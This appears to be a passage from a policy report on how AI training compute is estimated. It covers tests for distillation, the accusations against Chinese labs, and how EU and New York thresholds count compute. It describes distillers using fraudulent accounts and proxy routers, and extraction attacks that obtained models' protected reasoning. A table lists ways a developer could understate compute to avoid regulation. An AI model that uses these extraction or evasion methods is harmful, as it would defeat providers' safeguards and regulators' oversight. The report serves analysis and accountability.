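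Lee and colleagues measured resemblance more directly, by having a model rate from 1 to 5 how similar each model's answers were to GPT-4o's. V3 scored 4.10, Llama 3.1 70B 3.63, and an earlier version of GPT-4o itself 4.24. To validate the scale, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. Since they trained and tested on the same data, this shows that the score rises with heavy imitation, but not that it can detect distillation on other questions.

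Other researchers have designed tests specifically for distillation. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) presents a test that requires the student's weights but not the teacher's, and can be set up to pick the most likely teacher from a list. If the real teacher is not on the list, the test will pick the wrong model. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) presents a test that looks for traces of how a mixture-of-experts teacher divides its work, and requires only query access to both models.

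### Text from other models on the web

The web contains a lot of text written by ChatGPT, Claude and other models, including conversations that begin with the assistant introducing itself. A developer that collects web pages for pre-training will therefore train on its rivals' outputs even if it never queries their models. In the test by Lee and colleagues, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave a false identity in 28.8% of attempts, slightly more often than V3. The comparison is rough because V3 had been through post-training.

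Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, found that Z.ai's model GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu call this "very weak evidence" of distillation, because GLM-5 could have picked up the name from AI-generated pages on the web. Their assessment seems right, since the finding makes it very likely that GLM-5's training data included text by Claude but doesn't show how the text got there.

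Statistical resemblance is no easier to interpret. *TokenPrint* also measured how often various models agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on the most likely first token of an answer.

| Model | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 | Known history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.86 | No documented distillation from DeepSeek |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B and 14B | 0.85 | DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | Released before V3 |
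| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.79 | DeepSeek trained it on R1's answers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | Released before V3 |

An analyst who treated agreement above 0.80 as a sign of distillation would wrongly flag Qwen2.5-7B, which came out before V3 existed, and miss the Llama student. Agreement also doesn't show which model influenced the other, if either did. V3 might resemble Qwen2.5 because DeepSeek trained on text from Qwen, or because both companies used similar web pages.

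Comparing a model with its earlier version works better. For example, training on R1's answers raised Llama's agreement with V3 from 0.69 to 0.79. But if a model was built from scratch, outsiders have no earlier version to compare it with.

A convincing test for distillation would need control models from other developers, trained at about the same time on similar web data but known not to have used the alleged teacher. The teacher must have been available before the student's training ended. Most importantly, the test would need a false-alarm rate measured on models whose training history is known.

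| Test | Material | Sample | True cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | 120 pairs | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | More than 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of accusations |
| Lee and colleagues, false identity | Answers | 8 models in the main comparison | Unknown | Unknown |

Benchmarks of models with known histories are beginning to appear. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses one called LeaFBench, which has 149 models, including distilled ones. All of them descend from seven base models, so an error rate measured on them may not apply to a new model such as GLM-5.

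Rare knowledge shared by two models can be stronger evidence of a common origin than general resemblance. In 2024, people suspected that Llama3-V was a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM. According to Zhang, the proof involved inscriptions on ancient oracle bones, which MiniCPM's developers had paired with modern characters in its training data. Llama3-V could also read the inscriptions, and it was unlikely to have learned that from the web. This kind of test depends on the original developer knowing what is unusual in its own data.

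Even a perfect test of resemblance between two models could not show whether a developer queried the teacher on purpose or bought a dataset that already contained the teacher's answers. The teacher's owner can see which accounts sent the queries, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rely partly on these records when they accuse others of distillation.

### Repeating a published recipe

Outsiders can also test a developer's account by following its published method and checking whether they get similar results. DeepSeek's account of R1 was a good candidate because its central claim was surprising. DeepSeek said it had taught a base model to reason using reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples from a teacher.

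In March 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, a detailed attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's result. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model on which DeepSeek had also tried its method, and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported a score of 47%. The team reached only 30% with the standard version of DeepSeek's algorithm. After several changes, including skipping questions on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, they reached 50% in about half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

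The result supports DeepSeek's claim that the method works. The initial gap also suggests that DeepSeek's first paper left out important details. Some other reproductions are weaker evidence. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, for example, was trained on solutions that R1 had written, so its success shows that R1's solutions are useful training data but doesn't show that DeepSeek made R1 as it described.

A successful replication shows that a method is sufficient, but the original developer may have done something else as well. *DAPO* doesn't confirm R1's 147,000 GPU-hours, because it describes training a different and much smaller model. It also doesn't rule out the influence of model-written text, because Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5's pre-training data, which may contain worked solutions by other models. Testing whether reinforcement learning can produce the same reasoning without such solutions would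 require a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release.

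## Weighing the accusations of distillation from rival models

No test on a released model can yet establish that its developer trained it on a rival model's answers, so the public accusations rest mainly on what the companies whose models were allegedly distilled saw in their own customer traffic. Since January 2025, American companies and officials have accused at least six Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

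### The accusations and the evidence offered

OpenAI made the first accusation days after DeepSeek released R1, telling the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article arguing for sanctions, adds that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence". Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published prompts, account records or a count of requests.

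OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI stated that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically, and had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party routers that disguised their requests. That month, Google's threat-intelligence group reported similar attempts on Gemini and said these had increased over the previous year.

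Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, and over 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's requests were mostly about reasoning and grading answers. MiniMax's concentrated on coding and tool use, and Moonshot's covered both of these among other things.

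The American government also made accusations that April. ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, described coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, which it said took place between 22 April and 5 June. In July, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 for its new model, Kimi K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

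On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory on the distillation of American models. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

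The advisory gets dates wrong in its account of DeepSeek. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve listed American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, when the only listed models that could have been on sale were those in the GPT-4 family. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek later released under the same names, but that would not explain the inclusion of Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. The list is therefore poor evidence about the original V3 and R1, the models at the centre of the cost dispute.

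OpenAI made a new accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that customers normally don't see. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons.

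The most recent major accusation appeared in the press in late October, when The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), which carries Reuters' summary, identifies the models allegedly trained this way as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and describes the sources as people with direct knowledge of the matter. An October 2026 summary on the Thai news site RYT9 adds that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that no public technical evidence supports the allegations.

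### The replies

DeepSeek acknowledged in its revised R1 paper of September 2025 that some web pages in the pre-training data of V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. It said it had not deliberately included such text in the last phase of pre-training. DeepSeek also told the paper's reviewers that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American.

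The denial is plausible. OpenAI showed customers only a summary of the reasoning of o1, the leading reasoning model at the time, and other teams have since shown that reinforcement learning on a base model works without examples from a teacher model. But the denial covers only OpenAI's models and R1, while Anthropic's accusation concerns Claude and gives no dates for DeepSeek's requests.

Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xia. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports Xia's argument that Moonshot would have had 15 days to research, distil, train and release a frontier model, because Fable came out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July.

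Anthropic had in fact launched Fable 5 on 9 June, which leaves 36 days. Fifteen days would be far too short to pre-train a model like K3, but even that could be enough to fine-tune one that was nearly finished. DeepSeek needed only about 80 hours on 512 chips to train R1 once it had the base model and the fine-tuning data. Xia's argument therefore rules out that K3 was trained on Fable's answers from the start, but not that it was trained on them in a late phase. The same applies to V4.1-Flash 1017, which DeepSeek launched about six weeks after Astra's release.

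Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers also criticized the case against K3 for its lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Such innovations are compatible with distillation, since a company can improve a model's design and still train it on a rival model's answers.

China's commerce ministry called the September advisory's accusations groundless and defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In a fuller Chinese version, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry adds that the advisory ties the interests of a few companies to national security and appears to endorse the regional restrictions in their user agreements.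 Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, likewise notes that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models.

Most of this doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, but objects to competitors using false accounts to get around its terms and its ban on commercial access from China. An American company does nothing comparable when it trains on the outputs of an open-weight model whose licence allows it. But permission is irrelevant to estimating how a model was made, because a teacher model contributes just as much to its student whether or not the teacher's owner agreed.

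Just Security also discusses the charge that American developers are being hypocritical, because they trained their own models on text from the web, often without permission and perhaps unlawfully. This is a reasonable objection to the accusers' moral position, but it is not evidence about whether the exchanges took place.

The accusers have strong interests in being believed. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheaper Chinese models, and Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls, stating that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If the security agencies relied on the companies' own reports, their advisory adds authority but no independent evidence. Still, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are rivals, and they reported similar activity in the same month. Large-scale unauthorized collection is a more likely explanation than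 all three making it up. It is much less certain how much of it each Chinese company was responsible for and what each gained.

### What only the accuser can see

A company that sells access to a model can see the account, IP address and time of each request, the customer's payment method, and the full text of the prompt and answer. Anthropic based its attributions on these records.

For DeepSeek, it cites accounts with identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and says request metadata led to specific researchers at the company. For Moonshot, it says metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. It adds that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms.

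The case depends on the connections between accounts, because sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average about 700 per account, which would be ordinary for someone who uses Claude for programming. Anthropic argues that it is not ordinary for near-identical prompts, all aimed at one narrow skill, to arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The MiniMax case has the most revealing detail. Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and compared the timing of the activity with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest customers also switch to new models quickly, so the switch alone proves little. But if the accounts were working together and asking for material suited to training, the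 switch suggests that someone was directing them to collect answers from the best model available.

Nobody could recover any of this from MiniMax's released model. Training adjusts the weights using only the text, so they can't record which account obtained an answer or who paid for it. Answers collected through false accounts affect the weights in the same way as identical answers bought from a data company.

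Anthropic's logs end when Claude's answer reaches the customer, so they can show that a company collected answers, but not that it trained on them, or in which model. The security agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, so some of its traffic may have been ordinary work, even if it broke Anthropic's terms. Proxy services also make distillation harder to count. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, but doesn't explain how it separated the two.

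Fully demonstrating distillation would require both the accuser's logs and the accused company's training data. The accuser could more practically let an independent auditor examine the logs. This would at least test the attribution without exposing other customers' data or the methods used to detect the accounts.

Accusers could also create evidence that outsiders can check. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they are less useful for training. A company could also mark its answers this way, for example by giving the suspected accounts 20 harmless false facts that it gives nobody else, then asking the student model about them after its release. If an unrelated model had a 1% chance of stating each false fact, independently of the others, the chance of it stating five or more would be about one in 700,000. A positive result would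 connect the logs to a particular released model, which none of the accusations so far has publicly done. The test would fail if the developer filtered out the false facts or they leaked onto the web, and it would mislead any honest customers whom the company wrongly suspected.

### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic gives the number of exchanges but not their length. The table uses an assumed length of 5,355 tokens for each exchange with Claude, which is the average for R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples.

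| Company | Exchanges | Tokens (billions) | Share of V3's 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens | Size relative to R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.8 | 0.005% | 0.19 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 18 | 0.12% | 4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 70 | 0.47% | 16 |
| All three | 16.55 million | 89 | 0.6% | 21 |

The table's 89 billion tokens would be very little pre-training text. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could have processed them in about eight hours at the speed it reached when training V3. Long programming sessions might contain ten times as many tokens as the table assumes, but even that would be only 6% of V3's pre-training data. The agencies' figure for six companies, "billions of tokens", is no larger in scale. If outputs from American models made up a substantial part of any Chinese model's pre-training data, they must have come mostly from the web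 or from undisclosed collection.

Compared with fine-tuning datasets, however, the collections are large. Moonshot and MiniMax collected several times as many exchanges as the 800,000 R1 examples that DeepSeek used to train Qwen2.5-32B. Without any reinforcement learning, that model scored 72.6% on AIME's mathematics problems, compared with 47% when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning instead. A few billion tokens of a good teacher model's answers can therefore make a large difference to a model that has already been through pre-training.

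The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are only a fifth of R1's set, but some may have had more influence than their length suggests. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training, so 150,000 grades would have covered less than 3% of them. But DeepSeek could have used the grades to train its own grading model, which could then score millions of answers. A developer can also ask a teacher to write new problems. R1's reinforcement learning used about 150,000 questions, which happens to match the number of exchanges.

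However, ordinary testing could produce the same number of exchanges. Developers routinely run their own models and their rivals' on the same tests to compare them, and DeepSeek's V3 paper includes results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, has about 14,000 questions, so ten runs would take 140,000 exchanges. Distinguishing testing from distillation therefore requires looking at the prompts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which a developer would be unlikely to do just to measure a rival's score.

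The content of the answers affects how much a student learns from them. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, on its safeguards. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained students on coding and defensive security tasks. Those that learned from a teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from high-level summaries of it. By that measure, the 16,000 prompts OpenAI saw over two days in July, equal in number to 2% of R1's fine-tuning examples, could have taught a student more than many ordinary exchanges would. The reasoning that DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to reconstruct falls somewhere between exact reasoning and a summary, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't show how useful it would be.

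O'Shei also reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The 54.0% rate makes The Information's report about Astra somewhat more credible, since a determined developer might have obtained valuable training material, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek or Moonshot did so.

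The disclosed volumes are too small to have replaced pre-training but large enough to have shaped post-training. They neither prove nor rule out a large effect on any particular model. Just Security concedes that the gain from a distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside, though it argues that Chinese efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The published numbers do not support calling distillation the "critical core" of Chinese development, particularly for DeepSeek. However, the counts are minimums, because Anthropic's figures cover only the traffic to Claude that it detected, and a company could also have queried other American models.

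### Did the teacher's answers make V3 cheap?

The security agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. If they mean what DeepSeek would have had to pay for the data, the published number of exchanges would add little to that figure. 150,000 exchanges of 5,355 tokens each would cost about $12,000 at the $15 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hundred times as many would cost $1.2 million, about a fifth of the stated cost of V3. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost about $1 million at the same length and price. These amounts exclude the cost of the prompts and any payments to proxy services.

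If the agencies mean what the American companies spent to develop the teacher models, the sum is far larger, but DeepSeek never had to pay it, so it doesn't belong in an account of DeepSeek's spending. An estimate of what a company without access to those models would have to spend would include it.

DeepSeek separately released V3's base model, which has had no post-training. DeepSeek reports that this model beat the base version of Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, and outsiders can repeat the comparison because both sets of weights are public. Fine-tuning on Claude's or GPT-4o's answers during post-training can't explain that result. A small amount of well-chosen text late in pre-training could still have raised scores in mathematics and programming, so DeepSeek's denial about that phase matters. But most of V3's efficiency in pre-training probably came from its design and its data as a whole.

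### What distillation does to a compute estimate

V3's pre-training took 3.3×10^24 FLOP whether people or other models wrote the text, so the operation count is right either way. Distillation changes what a model can do with a given amount of training compute.

The 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers shows how large the change can be. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Qwen2.5 72B at 7.9×10^24 FLOP. If Alibaba trained the 32B model on the same number of tokens, its pre-training took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP. Training on R1's examples two or three times added between 1.7×10^21 and 2.5×10^21 FLOP, or at most 0.07%. An analyst who compared the model before and after would see a large improvement in reasoning for almost no additional compute. But the method requires R1, whose base model took another 3.3×10^24 FLOP to pre-train.

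There are two ways to include the teacher's compute, and they give very different results. One is to count only the compute it used to write the answers, about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. For all 89 billion tokens in Anthropic's case, and assuming a teacher with 100 billion active parameters, that is 1.8×10^22 FLOP, about half a percent of V3's pre-training compute.

Where there is evidence that a model was distilled from a teacher, it makes more sense to record the teacher beside the student's compute figure than to add the teacher's training compute to it. Epoch AI estimates 3.6×10^25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about eleven times DeepSeek-V3's total. Adding all of that to a student's figure would be misleading, because Anthropic trained Sonnet to serve its customers and would have done so without any students. If ten companies distilled it, the same operations would appear in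 ten totals.

If a model was distilled from a stronger one, its training compute can't be used to estimate how much is needed to reach the same capability without a teacher. Suppose a model trained with 3×10^24 FLOP learned an important skill this way. A developer without a teacher might need much more compute to match it, or might need only a better collection of problems. Knowing that distillation took place isn't enough to determine how large the difference is, or whether there is one. Measuring it would require training the same base model with and without the teacher's answers, as DeepSeek did with Qwen.

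This weakens some arguments about export controls. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* used V3's low GPU-hours as evidence that controls can't stop a country from building models near the frontier. Anthropic replies, in effect, that such models depend on access to American ones, so their efficiency doesn't show that the controls have failed. If Anthropic is right about a particular model, the model's compute shows what a developer could achieve with both its chips and a teacher model, and blocking access to the teacher might matter as much as blocking chips. But the published evidence doesn't establish that V3 depended on American models. The exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are undated, and the base model's scores are evidence against such dependence.

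Distillation can also distort estimates of efficiency trends. When researchers measure how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed score, they may count gains from a teacher model as progress in training methods. The student's developer may also have avoided experiments that the teacher's developer had to pay for. That could help explain why final training runs appear to have taken a larger share of R&D compute spending at MiniMax than at OpenAI, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish a real difference.

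This problem affects American models too. Other models wrote some of GPT-6 Astra's training data, so even an exact FLOP count for Astra would leave out some of the compute that made that data possible.

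## Deciding whether an estimate can support a legal or treaty limit

A law that imposes duties above a certain amount of training compute has to specify which operations count, including whether to count those used for synthetic data, teacher models and experiments. The EU, New York and California have all done this, but their rules differ from one another and from the conventions outside analysts use.

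### What the thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that the model isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

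The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out the counting rules. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the EU changed the Act in 2026, after the guidelines were published. Developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Later training by the same developer adds to the same model's total, so R1's total would include the compute used to train V3's base model.

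The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

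Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original law covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, as well as any model distilled from one of these. The amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause and followed California's definition. At Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, so the compute and cost tests would have roughly coincided in 2025. As chips became cheaper, the cost test would have exempted ever larger training runs.

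| Compute used for | EU guidelines | New York | Usual outside operation count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Left out or recorded separately |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Generating public synthetic data | Need not count | Not mentioned | Left out |
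| Training a teacher or reward model | Need not count | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Failed experiments and model evaluations | Need not count | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Need not count | Not mentioned | Left out |

The Commission lets developers estimate compute from operations, from chips and time, or by other methods. It asks for a figure that is accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) had suggested treating models with 1-bit parameters differently. They calculated that the usual multiplier of 6 could fall to 0.16 for these models, because 1-bit arithmetic uses so little energy. A developer could then have done about 38 times as much 1-bit arithmetic before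 reaching the threshold.

### How accurate an estimate has to be

An estimate shows whether a model is above or below a threshold only if the threshold is outside the estimate's margin of error. The table applies this test to the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, using the Commission's 30% margin and the 90% ranges of Epoch AI's confidence classes. For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the values in the last two columns are ten times as large.

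| Estimate | Margin of error | Clearly below the line if under | Clearly above the line if over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own, under the EU guidelines | 30% | 7.7×10^24 | 1.4×10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "confident" | Factor of 3 | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^25 |
| Epoch AI, "likely" | Factor of 10 | 10^24 | 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, "speculative" | Factor of 31 | 3.2×10^23 | 3.1×10^26 |

Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 (2.1×10^25) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10^26) are both above the EU line, but with an error factor of 31, either model could be below it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the model crossed the line is about 64% for GPT-4 and 90% for Opus 4. At 90%, a regulator would have good reason to ask for the developer's records but weak grounds for a fine.

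Borderline cases will probably become more common at the American threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds only to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would require raising the threshold regularly.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the EU line

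V4-Pro's pre-training count of 9.7×10^24 FLOP is 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another 3×10^23 FLOP would take the model over it, and DeepSeek could have used that much in several ways.

Fine-tuning on about 1 trillion tokens would be enough, as would about 600 billion tokens in the last stage of post-training, in which V4-Pro generates answers and learns from its specialist teachers' predictions. The second figure assumes 10 FLOP per active parameter per token, as for R1-Zero, with one teacher replacing the reference model. R1-Zero probably generated only 20 to 35 billion tokens, so 600 billion would be a large increase, but *DeepSeek-V4* gives no token count for this stage.

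The specialists are an important exception. DeepSeek trained more than ten of them, with different versions for different levels of reasoning effort. If ten specialists had each generated 60 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, training them would have closed the gap. But the European Commission lets developers exclude the training of teacher models, even when the teacher is a version of the same model. DeepSeek could therefore leave out the specialists' training, which may be the largest part of V4's post-training.

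The compute used to generate private synthetic data could also make up the difference. A model with as many active parameters as V4-Pro would use 3×10^23 FLOP to generate about 3 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek kept one sample in ten, as in the Commission's example, it would have been left with 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of V4-Pro's pre-training data.

DeepSeek's 10% figure for V3.2's post-training could refer to operations or to GPU-hours, so it doesn't establish whether V4-Pro exceeds the limit. The same ratio would put V4-Pro well over the limit if it refers to operations, but could leave the model just under if it refers to GPU-hours.

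The choice of counting method matters more than the gap. The Commission gives the six-operations rule as an approximation for some dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Its general formula counts all the operations in each pass through the model. Under that formula, V4-Pro's attention and multi-token prediction would bring the total to roughly 1.1×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues similarly give 3.8×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B by the simple rule and 4.06×10^25 by a detailed count.

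V4-Pro therefore probably crossed the EU threshold, if DeepSeek's token count is right. But a developer that reported 9.7×10^24 when the true figure was 1.1×10^25 would still be within the Commission's 30% tolerance. An outsider can't confirm from the release whether the model crossed the threshold, because the release omits the lengths of the training documents, the amount of synthetic data and the volume of post-training.

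DeepSeek's own records could settle the question, but the Act may not require the company to prepare the relevant documentation. Developers of openly licensed models are exempt from much of that duty under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. If V4-Pro's licence qualifies, DeepSeek would have to prepare the documents only if the model were already over the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission could still request information under a separate power.

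### If a developer wants to mislead

So far, this analysis has assumed that DeepSeek reported its figures honestly. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation or conceal restricted chips would have reason to understate its compute, while one seeking investors might overstate it. The table lists ways a developer could make the total look smaller.

| Input | Possible misstatement | Public evidence that could contradict it | What would escape notice |
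|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Reporting fewer than the model processed | Published batch sizes and step counts that give a different total | A false total with consistent settings, or with none published |
| Parameters | Stating too few, or releasing a cut-down version of a larger model | The weights, or a published parent model | An unreleased parent, or a closed model's true size |
| Chips | Reporting fewer chips or a slower type | An implied speed above the chips' peak, delivery dates, or hardware traces in the weights | The number of chips, if the implied speed is plausible |
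| Hours | Leaving out part of the run | An implied speed above the chips' peak | Any omission that leaves a plausible speed |
| Number format | Claiming a slower format than the one used | An operation count that doesn't match | A false format combined with a false token count |
| Earlier runs | Presenting continued training as a complete run | A match with an older public model's weights | A start from unreleased weights |
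| Teacher models | Denying that private synthetic data came from a teacher | The teacher's owner's records, or marked answers | An internal teacher, or a dataset bought privately |

The token count is the easiest input to falsify. V4-Pro's pre-training would have reached 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on 35 trillion and reported 33 trillion, no one could tell from the weights or the test scores. DeepSeek also published no GPU-hours for V4, and without them a false token count is less likely to contradict a developer's other figures.

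It is much harder to lie about the number of parameters in an open-weight model, because anyone can count them. But the count covers only what the developer released. Zhang could show which layers Meta had removed to make Llama 3.2 1B because the larger model Meta had cut down was public. If Meta had kept that model secret, an operation count based on the 1B model's size would have missed most of the compute used to make it.

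Misreporting the number format used in training mainly distorts hardware estimates. For example, multiplying DeepSeek-V3's pre-training GPU-hours by the H800's BF16 peak and the 17% utilization measured against its FP8 peak would give 1.6×10^24 FLOP, half the real figure. Anyone who knew the model's active parameters and training tokens could catch that mistake, whether or not it was deliberate.

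Developers have more room to hide compute in earlier training runs. A developer could train ten models with 9×10^24 FLOP each, then merge them into one. The European Commission would count the compute used to train all ten, a total of 9×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues had recommended counting only the largest component of a mixture of experts built from existing models, but acknowledged that developers might use this rule to hide compute. Outsiders can identify the models that were merged only if they have those models' weights for comparison.

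A developer can keep a model under a compute limit, without making any false statement, by distilling it from a model trained with more compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 5×10^25 FLOP, never releases it, and distils it into a student trained with 8×10^24 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the student's total includes the compute used to generate the teacher's private answers but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the developer never offers the teacher in the EU, that training may fall outside the rules. New York's original clause on distilled models would have covered the student if the teacher had been above the state's own limits. But the state would have had to prove that distillation took place, and no test of a released model can yet do that reliably.

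### Bounds that an outsider can defend

Developers have more reason to understate compute when a law is involved, so their disclosures are often better evidence of a minimum than of an exact amount. Meta states that it trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model would have crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 4.1 trillion, so it could be below the threshold only if Meta had overstated the token count nearly fourfold. An analyst can therefore defend the claim that training took more than 10^25 FLOP without defending an exact figure.

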